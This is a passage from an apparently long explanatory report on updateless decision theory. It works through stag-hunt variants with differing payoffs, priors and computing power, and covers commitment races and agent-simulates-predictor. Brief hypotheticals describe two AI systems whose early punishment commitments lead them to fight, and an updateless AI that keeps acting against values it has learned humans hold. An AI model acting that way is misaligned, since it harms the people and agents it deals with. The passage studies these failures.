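The seats may no longer agree if the partner is unreliable. The driver prefers stag when q exceeds 0.6, and the ambusher when q exceeds 0.75. An agent that averages over seats, with the same q in each, chooses stag when 4.5q > 3, or q > 0.67. If q is 0.7, the joint policy is stag in both seats, but stag is worth only 2.8 to the ambusher, who could have had 3 from hare. So when partners are not copies, a hunt that would benefit both if it succeeded can still have a lower expected payoff than hare for one of them.

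### When one seat pays for the other

Suppose instead that a successful hunt gives the driver 9 and the ambusher 2, with every other payoff unchanged. The average over seats rises to 5.5, so the joint policy favours stag more strongly. But the ambusher now gets 2 from the hunt, which is less than the 3 available from hare.

For the ambusher, this is no longer a stag hunt. Hare pays more than stag whatever the driver does, so joint stag is not an equilibrium. No degree of logical correlation can justify the ambusher choosing stag on self-interested grounds, because even if q is 1, the ambusher gets 2 from stag and 3 from hare.

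*Two Types of Updatelessness* draws a similar distinction. In "all-upside" cases, an agent does better in its actual situation by reasoning from its earlier point of view. In "mixed-upside" cases, the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes exist, and whether the policy is worthwhile depends entirely on the prior. With a reliable partner, the hunt with payoffs of 5 and 4 is all-upside, and the hunt with payoffs of 9 and 2 is mixed-upside. The post suggests that the two kinds may need different mechanisms, since a theory can offer more objective guarantees in all-upside cases.

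A commenter there replied that an agent that could modify itself beforehand would accept the mixed-upside policy too. For the hunter, this is true only if it could have become the driver. Let d be the probability, before the roles are assigned, that the agent will drive. Joint stag is then worth 9d + 2(1 − d), which exceeds 3 when d is above 1/7. An agent whose role was decided by a fair coin toss therefore has ample reason to adopt the policy in advance, but a machine built specifically to wait in ambush may never have had a chance of becoming the driver.

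Concern for the driver can have the same effect as that chance. If the ambusher values each unit of the driver's payoff at w units of its own, it compares 2 + 9w for joint stag with 3 + 3w for joint hare, and prefers stag when w exceeds 1/6. The two conditions are equivalent because a 1/7 chance of driving gives the driver's payoff one sixth of the weight of the ambusher's.

### The original position

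Reasoning as though one did not yet know one's place is much older than updateless decision theory. Harsanyi used it in ethics in the 1950s. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) traces his impartial-observer theorem to a 1953 paper. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes a 1955 passage in which he imagines someone with an equal chance of being put in anyone's place. That person's preferences, if rational, must follow the "arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals in the society". For the two hunters, that mean is 5.5 for joint stag and 3 for joint hare.

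Harsanyi meant this as an account of moral judgement. He noted that a person can morally disapprove of an unequal distribution of income that benefits him and still prefer it. Likewise, an ambusher can accept that the joint hunt is better from an impartial standpoint and still go after the hare. Harsanyi's average gives him a reason to take part in the joint hunt only if he also has a motive to act impartially or had a real chance of being the driver.

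Averaging payoffs across different programs also raises a problem of units. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so multiplying all of an individual's utilities by a positive number doesn't change that individual's preferences. If we multiply the driver's payoffs by 0.1, the driver gains 0.6 from the hunt and the ambusher still loses 1. The average now favours hare, although neither hunter's preferences have changed. Copies that share a utility function can use its scale for both roles, but two separately built programs need an agreed rate for converting between their utilities. The hunt with payoffs of 5 and 4 avoids the problem because both hunters gain from it whatever the rate.

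Kollin considers the original position in a footnote on whether two agents with unequal computing power could settle on the same approximation of their decision theory. The stronger agent might accept the weaker one's method if it were updateless about which of them had more power. Kollin has three doubts about this:

- The agents would need a high enough prior probability of being on the other side of the game in some nearby branch of possibilities, which is not obvious.
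- The stronger agent would have to leave computing power unused or give up its best approximation, and it is unclear that it would want to.
- This looks like mixed-upside updatelessness, which arguably reduces in part to preferences.

For the last point Kollin cites Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano imagines that someone copies him and sends the copies to two cities. A bell will ring in only one of them. Until he learns which city he is in, he doesn't care which copy stubs a toe. Once he hears the bell, he cares far more about the copy who heard it. He regards this as a change in what he wants, and thinks that much apparently updateless behaviour comes from preferences that don't change in this way.

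The hunt that pays 9 and 2 fits Christiano's account well. An ambusher that still values the driver's payoff after learning its own role will hunt stag, and one that has stopped valuing it will not, even if the two agree on every fact about the hunt. But Christiano has a natural reason to care about both copies in his example, since before the copying he expects both to continue his life. Two unrelated programs have no such history. An ambusher that hunts stag for the sake of an unrelated driver is altruistic towards a stranger, whatever decision theory it follows.

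In an ordinary stag hunt, Kollin's stronger agent may benefit from using the weaker agent's method even if it does not care about the weaker agent and has no chance of being it. If using that method changes the outcome from both hunting hare to both hunting stag, the stronger agent gains 1, so the change is worthwhile as long as it loses less than 1 by using a cruder method. The loss becomes serious if it must also use that method for its other decisions.

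### A partner who reasons over the same seats

Even an agent with an equal chance of either seat can lose if it alone follows the joint policy. Suppose a fair coin assigns programs A and B to the seats in the hunt that pays 9 and 2.

| A's policy | B's policy | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag in both seats | Stag in both seats | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Stag in both seats | Stag only as driver | 1 | 6 |
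| Stag only as driver | Stag only as driver | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hare in both seats | Hare in both seats | 3 | 3 |

If A hunts stag in both roles, B does best by driving when it is the driver and deserting when it is the ambusher. B then averages 6 and A averages 1, which is less than A would get by hunting hare. Uncertainty about the roles therefore gives both programs a reason to prefer the joint policy, but each still has a reason to deviate from it if the other follows it. For a causal agent, this resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Trusting B does not give A a reason to hunt stag as the ambusher. A would have one only if the two policies were dependent or there were a binding agreement.

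The hunt that pays 5 and 4 creates no such temptation. If A hunts stag in both roles, B averages 4.5 if it does the same and 4 if it deserts when it is the ambusher. Once B is confident that A will follow the joint policy, self-interest is enough reason for B to follow it too.

Kollin reaches a similar conclusion about an approximating agent that reasons as though it were choosing the ideal theory's output. Being updateless about which agent is the ideal one might remove the asymmetry, but only if both agents are updateless about it. They would also need suitable priors, and agents with different priors may disagree about how likely each role was.

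Tohmé and Viglizzo take a stricter view of unlike roles. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to go out together, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet. Each gets 2 at their preferred event, 1 at the other, and nothing if they separate. No shared action is best for both, so the game has no superrational solution, even if the players randomise. The paper gives their preferred probabilities of boxing as 1/3 and 2/3, but these minimise their payoffs. The maxima are at 1 and 0, so the players still disagree. By the same definition, stag is justifiable in the hunt that pays 5 and 4, but neither action is in the hunt that pays 9 and 2.

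*Geometric UDT* proposes a rule that also leads to different choices in the two hunts. The rule divides the agent's prior into hypotheses and uses what the agent would do if it updated as the fallback. It then selects the policy that maximises the product of the gains over that fallback across the hypotheses. If we treat each seat as a hypothesis and joint hare as the fallback, stag gives gains of 2 and 1 in the hunt with payoffs of 5 and 4. The product is 2, so the rule selects stag. In the hunt with payoffs of 9 and 2, stag gives one seat a gain of 6 but the other a loss of 1, so the rule keeps hare.

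This rule helps unlike partners because multiplying one hunter's utilities by a constant does not change which policy has the largest product, so the programs do not need a rate of exchange between their utilities. But they do not get the average of 5.5 that two copies with an equal chance of either role could have had.

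## Updateless agents with different prior beliefs

Unlike two copies of one program, separately built programs may start with different beliefs, even if they share a decision procedure and occupy identical roles. Beliefs are an input to Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, so an agent A with beliefs P_A sets the node FDT(P_A, G, x), while an agent B with beliefs P_B sets FDT(P_B, G, x). The same function produces both outputs, just as addition produces the sums 6288 + 1048 and 6288 + 1049, but the formula provides no arrow from one output to the other.

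The example of the voters who remembered different breakfasts raised the same difficulty. That difference is easy to dismiss as irrelevant, but a disagreement about whether there are any stags is harder to dismiss.

### A wood that may have no stags

This example and the other worked hunts in this section are original to this report. When both hunters choose stag, each gets 4 if there are still stags in the wood and 0 if there are none. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3, as usual. Neither hunter can look before choosing. A's prior probability that there are stags is 0.9, and B's is 0.6.

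Suppose each agent reasons as if the other were its copy, so it compares joint stag with joint hare. Joint stag is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to A and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to B. So A hunts stag, B hunts hare, and A gets 0 whether or not there are stags.

A mistakenly assumed that q was 1. By its own beliefs, A should hunt stag only if 3.6q > 3, which requires q to exceed 0.83. B would need q to exceed 1.25, which is impossible, so B should hunt hare whatever A does.

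The conditional variant needs only evidence, not an arrow, but B's output is stronger evidence about A's than A's is about B's. Suppose the shared procedure returns stag whenever the probability of stags exceeds some cutoff. Neither agent has worked out the cutoff yet, and both think it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1. B's probability of stags is 0.6, so if B's output is stag, the cutoff is below 0.6 and A's output must be stag too. A's probability is 0.9, so if A's output is stag, the cutoff is below 0.9, and the chance that it is also below 0.6 is only 1/4. A, which wants the hunt, therefore learns little about B from its own choice.

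If each knows the other's prior, A can predict that B will hunt hare. A then hunts hare too, and both get 3. A avoids getting 0 but, by its own beliefs, misses a hunt worth 3.6.

Whether A should also lower its estimate depends on why B's is lower. If B has seen something that A hasn't, B's prior is evidence for A, and the two might pool their beliefs. The average of 0.9 and 0.6 is 0.75, which makes joint stag worth exactly 3, no better than hare. The geometric mean of their odds (9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1) gives a probability of 0.79, which makes joint stag worth 3.14. The result depends on the pooling method, so they would have to agree on one before they could agree on whether to hunt stag.

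The disagreement also gives them something to trade. Suppose A can bind itself to give B 3 from its own stores if they hunt stag together and find none. B then gets either 4 or 3, for an average of 3.6 by its own beliefs. A expects to give B the 3 one time in ten, so it averages 3.3. Both prefer this to hunting hare, but they need an enforceable contract, which would work just as well between two agents with unrelated programs.

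### What an observation changes

Now suppose both hunters can see whether there are fresh tracks before they choose, but remain updateless. If tracks are a perfect sign of stags, "stag after tracks, hare otherwise" is worth 3.9 to A and 3.6 to B, and both think it is the best joint policy. Their different priors do no harm here, because the hunters agree about what to do in each case and disagree only about how likely the cases are.

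The problem can return if the sign is imperfect. The table gives the value of each joint policy when the tracks have the stated probability of being right, which is the same whether or not there are stags.

| Joint policy | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Hare always | 3 | 3 |
| Stag always | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Stag only after tracks, right 100% of the time | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Stag only after tracks, right 80% of the time | 3.66 | 3.24 |
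| Stag only after tracks, right 70% of the time | 3.54 | 3.06 |

At 80%, both still choose to follow the tracks. At 70%, A prefers to always hunt stag, while B still prefers to follow the tracks. A then hunts stag alone when there are no tracks, which A expects 34% of the time. If A knows B's prior, it can avoid this by following the tracks too, which gives it 3.54.

Agents that update would make the same choices in this example, because what happens when there are tracks does not affect the payoffs when there are none. The difference in priors alone causes the mismatch, and updatelessness does not remove it.

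### Separate veils of ignorance

Demski earlier described policy selection as a way for an agent to play Stag Hunt with itself, but argues that it does not extend to playing with others. An updateless agent coordinates its possible selves by stepping behind a veil of ignorance, where it evaluates all of them using a single prior. A common prior is a reasonable assumption within one agent. Different agents tend to have similar beliefs because they have spent a long time learning about much the same world. An agent that steps behind the veil sets that learning aside, so it loses the main reason to expect its beliefs to match anyone else's. It also can't check which prior its partner is using without stepping back out from behind the veil.

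This weakens the appeal to an original position for partners in different roles. Two programs that average over the roles will agree on an answer only if their probabilities for the roles, and for everything else that matters, are similar.

Demski's further objection concerns timing. An updateless agent tries to settle its policy before other agents settle theirs, so that they must respond to it. This works well against agents that update. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. If an updateless driver has a fixed policy of going straight, an updating driver that learns of the policy will swerve. When both drivers are updateless, each tries to decide before learning about the other. A whole policy is more complicated than a single act, and hurrying leaves them less time and information for choosing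 one. Demski compares this to both players writing down their decisions simultaneously without seeing each other's. He had earlier proposed limiting how long an agent thinks before fixing its policy, but he doubts that this solves the problem of coordinating with others.

The comparison fits A and B, since the version of A that got 0 was the one that chose without considering B's prior.

### Learning which equilibrium to expect

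Demski concludes that agents need to learn in order to reach a good equilibrium. In most accounts, players come to expect the same equilibrium by playing repeatedly, in reality or in imagination. In fictitious play, for example, each player records the other's past choices and makes the best response to their observed frequencies.

Suppose the stags are certain to be there, and each hunter starts with an imaginary record of its partner's choices. In A's record, B hunted stag in 9 of 10 rounds, and in B's record, A did so in 6 of 10. After A hunts stag alone twice, its record falls to 9 of 12, exactly the 3/4 threshold, and both hunt hare from then on. Now suppose A starts with the same frequency but a longer record, 36 of 40. A hunts stag alone seven times, which raises B's record to 13 of 17, or 0.76. B joins in on the eighth round, and they hunt stag from then on. A loses 21 units of payoff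 in the seven failed hunts and recovers them over the next 21 hunts.

So learning can bring two agents with different starting beliefs to the same equilibrium, but which one they reach still depends on those beliefs and how firmly each agent holds them. Demski also points out that agents who learn about each other through repeated play are in a repeated game, and the folk theorem implies that such games have a great many equilibria, some of them very bad. He says this turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where cooperation is a possible equilibrium but the players still have to find it.

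Slepnev responded that there is no best player of multiplayer games, since the best choice depends on who else is playing. Another commenter supported this by arguing that if a game has several equilibria and the players aim for different ones, no strategy is best against every player.

Demski accepted this but didn't think it removed the problem. A lone agent has no strategy that is best in every environment either, yet decision theory can still identify the best strategy given the agent's uncertainty. He wanted an equally satisfying account of games, one that treats other agents as another part of the world to be uncertain about. Slepnev thought game theory already limits every decision theory, because it describes what players can achieve however they reason. Both points hold in the two-prior hunt. A has a clear best choice given its beliefs about B, but its decision theory does not supply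 those beliefs.

### Deciding in advance what to respond to

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that updatelessness does not solve most coordination problems. An updateless agent can still learn, but it decides in advance which later information its acts will depend on. If its act depends on what its partner does, it can respond well, but its partner can also manipulate it. In the game of Chicken, for example, a driver who swerves whenever the other driver is committed to going straight will never crash, but gives others a reason to make that commitment.

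According to Soto, no rule for managing this trade-off works for every set of beliefs. The agent has to settle it using its prior, before finding out whether that prior was any good. Agents with different priors will therefore make their choices depend on different things, and their policies may be incompatible. For example, B's policy used the 70% tracks, while A's ignored them.

Soto argues that an agent would not escape the problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on everything the agent had learned, and a partner could manipulate the decision instead.

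Yudkowsky objected that updatelessness is what prevents an agent from being harmed by information. An updateless agent reacts to each discovery as its past self would have wanted, so it never has to stay ignorant. Soto agreed with this description but thought the problem remained, because what the past self would have wanted depends on its prior. Soto seems right where agents disagree. Yudkowsky's argument shows that, by A's own prior, A has no reason to regret following its policy, but it doesn't show that B's policy will match.

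Another commenter proposed that agents should update on the results of their own computations but not on observations, so that they would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that computations and observations can be sharply separated, and that everyone would give up the advantage of committing before thinking. Even if everyone did, the proposal would help A and B only if they disagreed because one had reasoned further than the other. If they started with different beliefs about the wood, no amount of computation would make them agree.

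A more constructive reply was that updateless agents could choose a joint policy, using a rule from social choice theory (the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision) to score the options. In the hunt without tracks, different rules give different answers:

- Adding the two hunters' expected payoffs gives 6 for joint stag and 6 for joint hare, which is a tie.
- Maximising the lower of the two expected payoffs selects hare.
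- Pooling the hunters' odds first and then maximising selects stag.

Soto had already raised this difficulty with the same commenter. An agent that holds to its own idea of fairness can't assume its partner will adopt that idea, because the partner may instead punish ideas of fairness that differ too much from its own.

Soto thinks we can assume that sufficiently intelligent agents would find a way to succeed at tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but not at a task like beating a copy of oneself. More intelligent agents can devise better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take advantage of each other. How much this matters depends on the game. In the standard stag hunt, neither player gains by tricking the other out of hunting stag together, so greater intelligence should mostly help them coordinate.

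### Commitment races

When agents do gain at each other's expense, they may race to decide first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to any credible commitment it learns about, so each has a reason to commit before it learns what the other has done. Being first need not depend on clock time, because an agent can lose the race merely by thinking about its opponent long enough to predict the opponent's commitment.

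Agents that rush to make commitments may make bad ones. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit early on to punishing anyone who bullies them. The first defines bullying as demanding more than a standard theory of bargaining allows, and the second uses a rival theory, so when they meet years later, they fight.

The standard stag hunt is unusually safe in this respect, because a hunter that commits to stag first gives its partner a reason to hunt stag, and both get 4. But different priors alone can create a race to commit first. Suppose there are two woods, and the hunters must go to the same one. A gives the north wood a 0.95 chance of having stags and the south wood 0.8, while B reverses these probabilities. Each hunter then values a joint hunt at 3.8 in its favourite wood and 3.2 in the other. Both prefer either hunt to hare, but each gains 0.6 if it can commit to its own favourite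 before the other does. If both commit to their own favourites at once, each waits alone and gets 0.

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that such races occur only between agents that give in too easily. Suppose two players are dividing $10, and one demands $6 although the other thinks $5 is fair. The second can agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the demand yields less than $5 on average. The same approach would work in the two woods. If it is fair to choose the wood by tossing a coin, A's fair share is 3.5. When A commits to the north, B can join it with a probability just under 3.5/3.8, or about 92%, and otherwise hunt hare. A then gains nothing by committing early, and B loses very little by resisting, because it gets 3 from hunting hare.

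This is a good answer if both hunters accept the coin toss as fair. Kokotajlo agreed that rational agents would probably handle such cases well, but was not confident that the AI systems people actually build would do so. Dai was less sure that a general solution exists even in theory, and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning into a decision theory. Yudkowsky then acknowledged a basic structural problem he did not know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution should have.

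Later work has not settled the matter. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an agent can resist this kind of influence by not simulating its opponent until it has committed. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that commitments could help AI agents trust each other, but that incompatible ones could lead to a race or conflict.

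Conditional commitments avoid some of the danger. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) develops a mechanism in which a proposal binds the agents only if all of them commit to it. If A proposed joint stag in the hunt with one wood, B would decline, and A could then hunt hare and get 3 instead of 0. The mechanism protects A, the more optimistic hunter, from its mistake, but it doesn't give B a reason to join. The paper also points out that earlier conditional schemes required agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

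### Revising the prior

If the trouble comes from acting forever on an early prior, one remedy is to let the agent revise that prior. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), consider agents that commit to a policy and later think of a new possibility. A closed-minded agent ignores it. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then switches to the policy that is best by that prior among those consistent with its past actions. Unlike in ordinary updating, the agent does not condition on its observations.

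Their example is a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a predictor that moves first. A normal predictor foresees her policy perfectly and swerves if she would go straight no matter what it does. A crazy predictor always goes straight. Alice gets −10 in a crash, −1 if she alone swerves, and 0 if the predictor alone swerves. If p is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, "always go straight" is worth −10p to her. "Swerve if the predictor goes straight" is worth −1, because both kinds of predictor go straight against it. She should therefore always go straight unless p exceeds 1/10.

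Now suppose Alice doesn't think of crazy predictors until she sees a predictor go straight. If her revised prior puts p above 1/10, the open-minded policy is to swerve. But a normal predictor can foresee this, so it goes straight to make her think of crazy predictors. Alice gets −1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have got 0.

Macé and colleagues show that no version of updatelessness can always be both optimal by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer optimality, because an agent that refuses to reconsider will also crash into predictors that really are crazy. In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a commenter objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The authors replied that revoking one does not give up expected value in the relevant sense. This is correct when expected value is calculated with the revised prior, but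 a normal predictor can still profit from Alice's willingness to revise.

Partners in a stag hunt have less reason to exploit each other's openness to new possibilities, and A might even use B's to help them both. Suppose A mentions a possibility B had never considered, that a second herd may have moved into the wood, and both give this a probability of 0.2. Under reverse Bayesianism, new possibilities leave the relative odds of the old ones unchanged. B's probability of stags then rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, still below the 3/4 above which B would hunt stag with a partner certain to do the same. To raise it above 3/4, the new possibility would need a probability above 0.375.

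Critics doubt that reverse Bayesianism holds in general, and Macé and colleagues do not commit to it. They treat the principles for setting priors as an input to their model. Two open-minded agents that become aware of the same possibilities will therefore end up with the same prior only if they also share those principles. The example of A and B comes close to ruling out shared principles.

Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) argues that updateless agents have trouble learning even when they are aware of everything relevant. An agent needs a broad prior to learn which world it is in, but a broad prior includes strange worlds. Demski imagines a Lizard World, where lizards reward agents for behaving in a certain way on Earth. An updateless agent that gives this world enough weight will obey the lizards forever, even after seeing that it is on Earth.

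The same thing could ruin a stag hunt even with a reliable partner and visible stags. Suppose B assigns a 1% prior probability to a world where someone gives it a large reward if its policy is to hunt hare on Earth. Hunting stag gains B only 1 on Earth, so any reward above 99 outweighs it. A, whose prior contains no lizards, could not guess this from B's decision procedure.

Demski suggests, as one possible requirement, that an agent should eventually absorb every fact. At each moment it would judge policies by the beliefs it would have held at some earlier time, and that earlier time would keep moving forward. B would then eventually stop obeying the lizards. Two such agents that saw the same evidence would usually end up judging policies by similar beliefs. But in the coin-toss example, such an agent would also eventually stop paying the $100 if it were asked again and again because of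 the same toss. Demski doesn't fully endorse the requirement, and offers it mainly to show how easily an updateless agent can fail to learn.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT*, which Demski published in November 2025, replaces the single prior with a bargain between the hypotheses in that prior. Demski's example is an AI system that assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that humans value puppies and that they value rainbows. Under each hypothesis, outcomes count in both possible worlds, including the one where the hypothesis is false. Puppies are harder to make, so always making rainbows has an expected value of 100, compared with 90 for always making puppies and 95 for making whichever humans turn out to want. An updateless system that maximizes expected value therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that humans value puppies.

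Demski's rule is to maximise the product of gains over the updating fallback. This amounts to replacing the agent's "honest" prior with a "fair" one, and the agent can't completely ignore either hypothesis under this rule.

The rule can leave agents with different priors choosing different policies, because the fallback depends on each agent's beliefs. The basic version of the product contains no probabilities, so two agents with the same list of hypotheses and the same fallback would choose the same policy, however they weighted the hypotheses. But in the hunt without tracks, if each hunter again expects its partner to match it, A's fallback is stag and B's is hare. Switching to hare would lose A 1 if there are stags and gain it 3 if there are none. A stays with stag because switching would lose under one hypothesis. Switching to stag would gain B 1 if there are stags and lose it 3 if there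 are none, so B stays with hare and the original mismatch remains.

Demski notes another weakness, which appears when two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite orders. No policy can then be an improvement under both, so the product never rises above zero and the rule can't recommend even a change that would be an improvement under every other hypothesis.

### Dai's reassessment

In 2023, Dai wrote that updateless theory might have been better presented as showing that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised, rather than as a clear advance. He was no longer sure it was on the right track. His list of open problems included commitment races and the general difficulty of game theory between updateless agents.

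Another was a population of mostly updateless agents and a few causal agents whom nobody can identify. If random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma once, the updateless agents cooperate and the causal ones exploit them, so a causal agent has no incentive to become updateless. This problem doesn't arise in the stag hunt, where a causal agent surrounded by stag hunters gets 4 by joining them and only 3 by hunting hare.

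Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, was more optimistic. She described agents that begin by aiming for the best payoff they think possible and gradually lower their demands as they learn what they can't get. Their priors affect how quickly they lower them. In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents that do so at very different speeds may end up defecting. In repeated games where a single outcome is best for everyone, such as the stag hunt, she expected the agents to converge on that outcome. The work was unpublished, and she corrected some of her claims during the exchange.

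If Kosoy is right, A and B could overcome their disagreement in a long series of hunts. Both would first try for 4, and if there were no stags they would fall back to the 3 that hare guarantees. In a single hunt, they could not lower their demands. Dai found her account plausible if the mathematics worked out, but said he would be unsatisfied if the choice of prior was arbitrary. Kosoy answered that the prior is subjective, and that no prior does best in every possible world.

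## An agent that can simulate its partner

Two hunters can hold the same beliefs about the wood and still differ in how much they can compute. In a problem usually called agent simulates predictor, updateless agents do worse because they can work out what the other side will do. This is surprising, since an agent with more computing power can always ignore its extra results and so should do at least as well as a weaker one.

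Gary Drescher thought of the problem, and Slepnev posted a version in 2011 under the title *Example decision theory problem*. As in Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a separate $1,000. But here the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's whole computation and see the result.

Once the agent has computed the prediction, it treats the prediction as fixed. If the closed box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. So the agent takes both. The predictor is too weak to run the agent, but it can infer that such an agent will compute the prediction and then take both boxes whatever the prediction is. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000, whereas a crude program that always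 takes only the closed box gets $1,000,000.

Before the simulation, the agent's choice of one box would have been good evidence that the closed box was full. Afterwards, the agent knows whether the box is full and its choice gives it no further evidence, so its computing power has removed the correlation.

Policy selection does not solve this problem, because UDT1.1 is updateless only about its observations. Policy selection does help when the boxes are transparent, where an agent does well with a policy of taking one box whatever it sees. Being able to compute the prediction is much like having transparent boxes, but UDT1.1 accepts every mathematical fact it can derive when it evaluates policies, so it cannot choose a policy as if the result of the computation were still unknown.

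### The proof-based version

Soares and Fallenstein describe a simple updateless agent that acts on proofs. It works through a list of outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through its policies and looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, that the policy leads to that outcome. It adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a game between an agent like this and a predictor. The agent can search through all proofs in PA for one showing that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. The predictor can only search proofs up to some length N, but it uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that PA never proves anything false. It fills the closed box only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box.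 For large enough N, the agent loses, as follows.

1. The predictor stops after a limited number of steps, so PA can prove what the predictor does by tracing its run.
2. If the predictor fills the box, PA proves that it does, and therefore that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. There is no such proof for taking one box, so the agent takes both.
3. If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA proves that too, and therefore that taking both boxes yields $1,000. There is no proof of anything better, so the agent again takes both.
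4. Steps 1 to 3 have a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor can prove that the agent takes both boxes.
5. The predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

The result changes if the two exchange abilities, so that the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N and the predictor searches all of PA. The predictor can now trace the agent's run in PA, and the agent can prove that the predictor will get its choice right. The agent proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000, finds no proof of a higher payoff, and takes one box. The predictor foresees this and fills the box. So the agent does well if it can trust the predictor but can't compute the prediction, and badly in the reverse case.

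The losing agent's axioms don't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue in its defense that it has no reason to expect an accurate prediction. As a commenter noted, it is still worrying that the agent proves taking one box yields $0, which is true only because the predictor foresaw that it would take both, and never finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000.

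*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* states the problem more cleanly but doesn't solve it. It shows that the failure doesn't come from the limits on proof length. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops, and so whether a given statement has a proof. A second-level oracle does the same for programs that can themselves consult a halting oracle. The post, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, gives the predictor a halting oracle for ZFC and gives the agent a second-level oracle but weaker axioms. The agent still takes both boxes, but it takes only one if the two exchange abilities.

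### Why the agent doesn't stop searching

An agent this powerful could presumably prove that acting on any proof longer than N earns it only $1,000. Its formal system allows this kind of self-reference, but the agent can't use the result, because its decision rule lets it act only on proofs that link one of its actions to a payoff. A theorem about the length of proofs doesn't do that. So the agent keeps searching until it reaches the long proof about taking both boxes, and acts on it.

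Finding the long proof does no harm if the agent disregards it, but the rule contains no instruction to disregard a valid proof or to stop thinking. Someone could add such an instruction for this problem, but researchers want a general theory that handles it without one.

One participant in the discussion of the problem suggested letting each proof use its own length as a premise. The payoff from acting on a proof could then depend on its length, and the agent might prefer a short proof that one box yields $1,000,000. The participant didn't know whether this would work, and the formal agent has no such feature.

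### The number game

The same weakness can cost an agent money against a human. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, also from Slepnev, in which a human and an updateless agent each write down an integer from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can fully simulate the human.

The human doesn't really understand updateless decision theory, but has heard that updateless agents are excellent predictors. The human therefore writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and settle for what is left. The agent does foresee this and writes 1, so the human gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

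Every pair of numbers that adds up to exactly 10 is an equilibrium, including 5 and 5. The agent computes the human's number before choosing its own, so the human decides which equilibrium they reach. Soares and Fallenstein compare the human's position to a first-mover advantage and find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent.

An agent that always wrote 5 would do better against a human who knew its policy, because the human would also write 5. It would get nothing against a human who wrote 9 regardless. A fixed policy helps only if the other player can learn of it and responds to it, which is also why agents may race to commit early.

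### A strong hunter and a weak hunter

A strong predictor does much better in the stag hunt. The analysis in this part and the later applications to hunters are this report's own.

Suppose the strong hunter can compute the weak hunter's move before choosing. Its best reply is always to match.

| Weak hunter's move | Strong hunter's payoff from stag | Strong hunter's payoff from hare | Strong hunter's reply | Weak hunter's payoff |
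|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 3 | Stag | 4 |
| Hare | 0 | 3 | Hare | 3 |

If the weak hunter foresees this, it hunts stag, because it gets 4 for stag and only 3 for hare. The strong hunter computes this choice and hunts stag too. Both get 4, so the difference in power harms neither of them.

The two hunters coordinate even though their programs may have nothing in common. The strong hunter's simulation runs the weak hunter's decision function, so the strong hunter's act is downstream of that function, like the act of a partner that copies the agent's output. So q is 1 for the weak hunter, even under the causal variant. The strong hunter doesn't need to consider dependence, because it already knows its partner's move.

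A weak hunter that follows causal decision theory has less reason to hunt stag, because its physical act doesn't cause the result of a simulation that the strong hunter may have run an hour ago. It will hunt stag only if it is already confident that the simulation showed it hunting stag. An expectation that the simulation showed it hunting stag is self-confirming, and so is the opposite expectation, as with exact copies.

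In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a strong player that cares only about its own payoff defects regardless of what it computes. The weak player foresees this and defects too, so each gets 1 instead of 2. The strong player's knowledge is harmful here because the player would use it to exploit a cooperative partner.

The weak hunter may still doubt that the simulation is accurate, since it can't run the strong hunter's program to check. If it thinks the strong hunter will match it on stag with probability 0.7, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, which is less than the 3 it gets from hare, so it hunts hare. The strong hunter computes this and hunts hare too. Both get 3, although the strong hunter would certainly have matched stag. Knowing that the weak hunter is mistaken doesn't help the strong hunter, because hunting stag alone would earn it 0.

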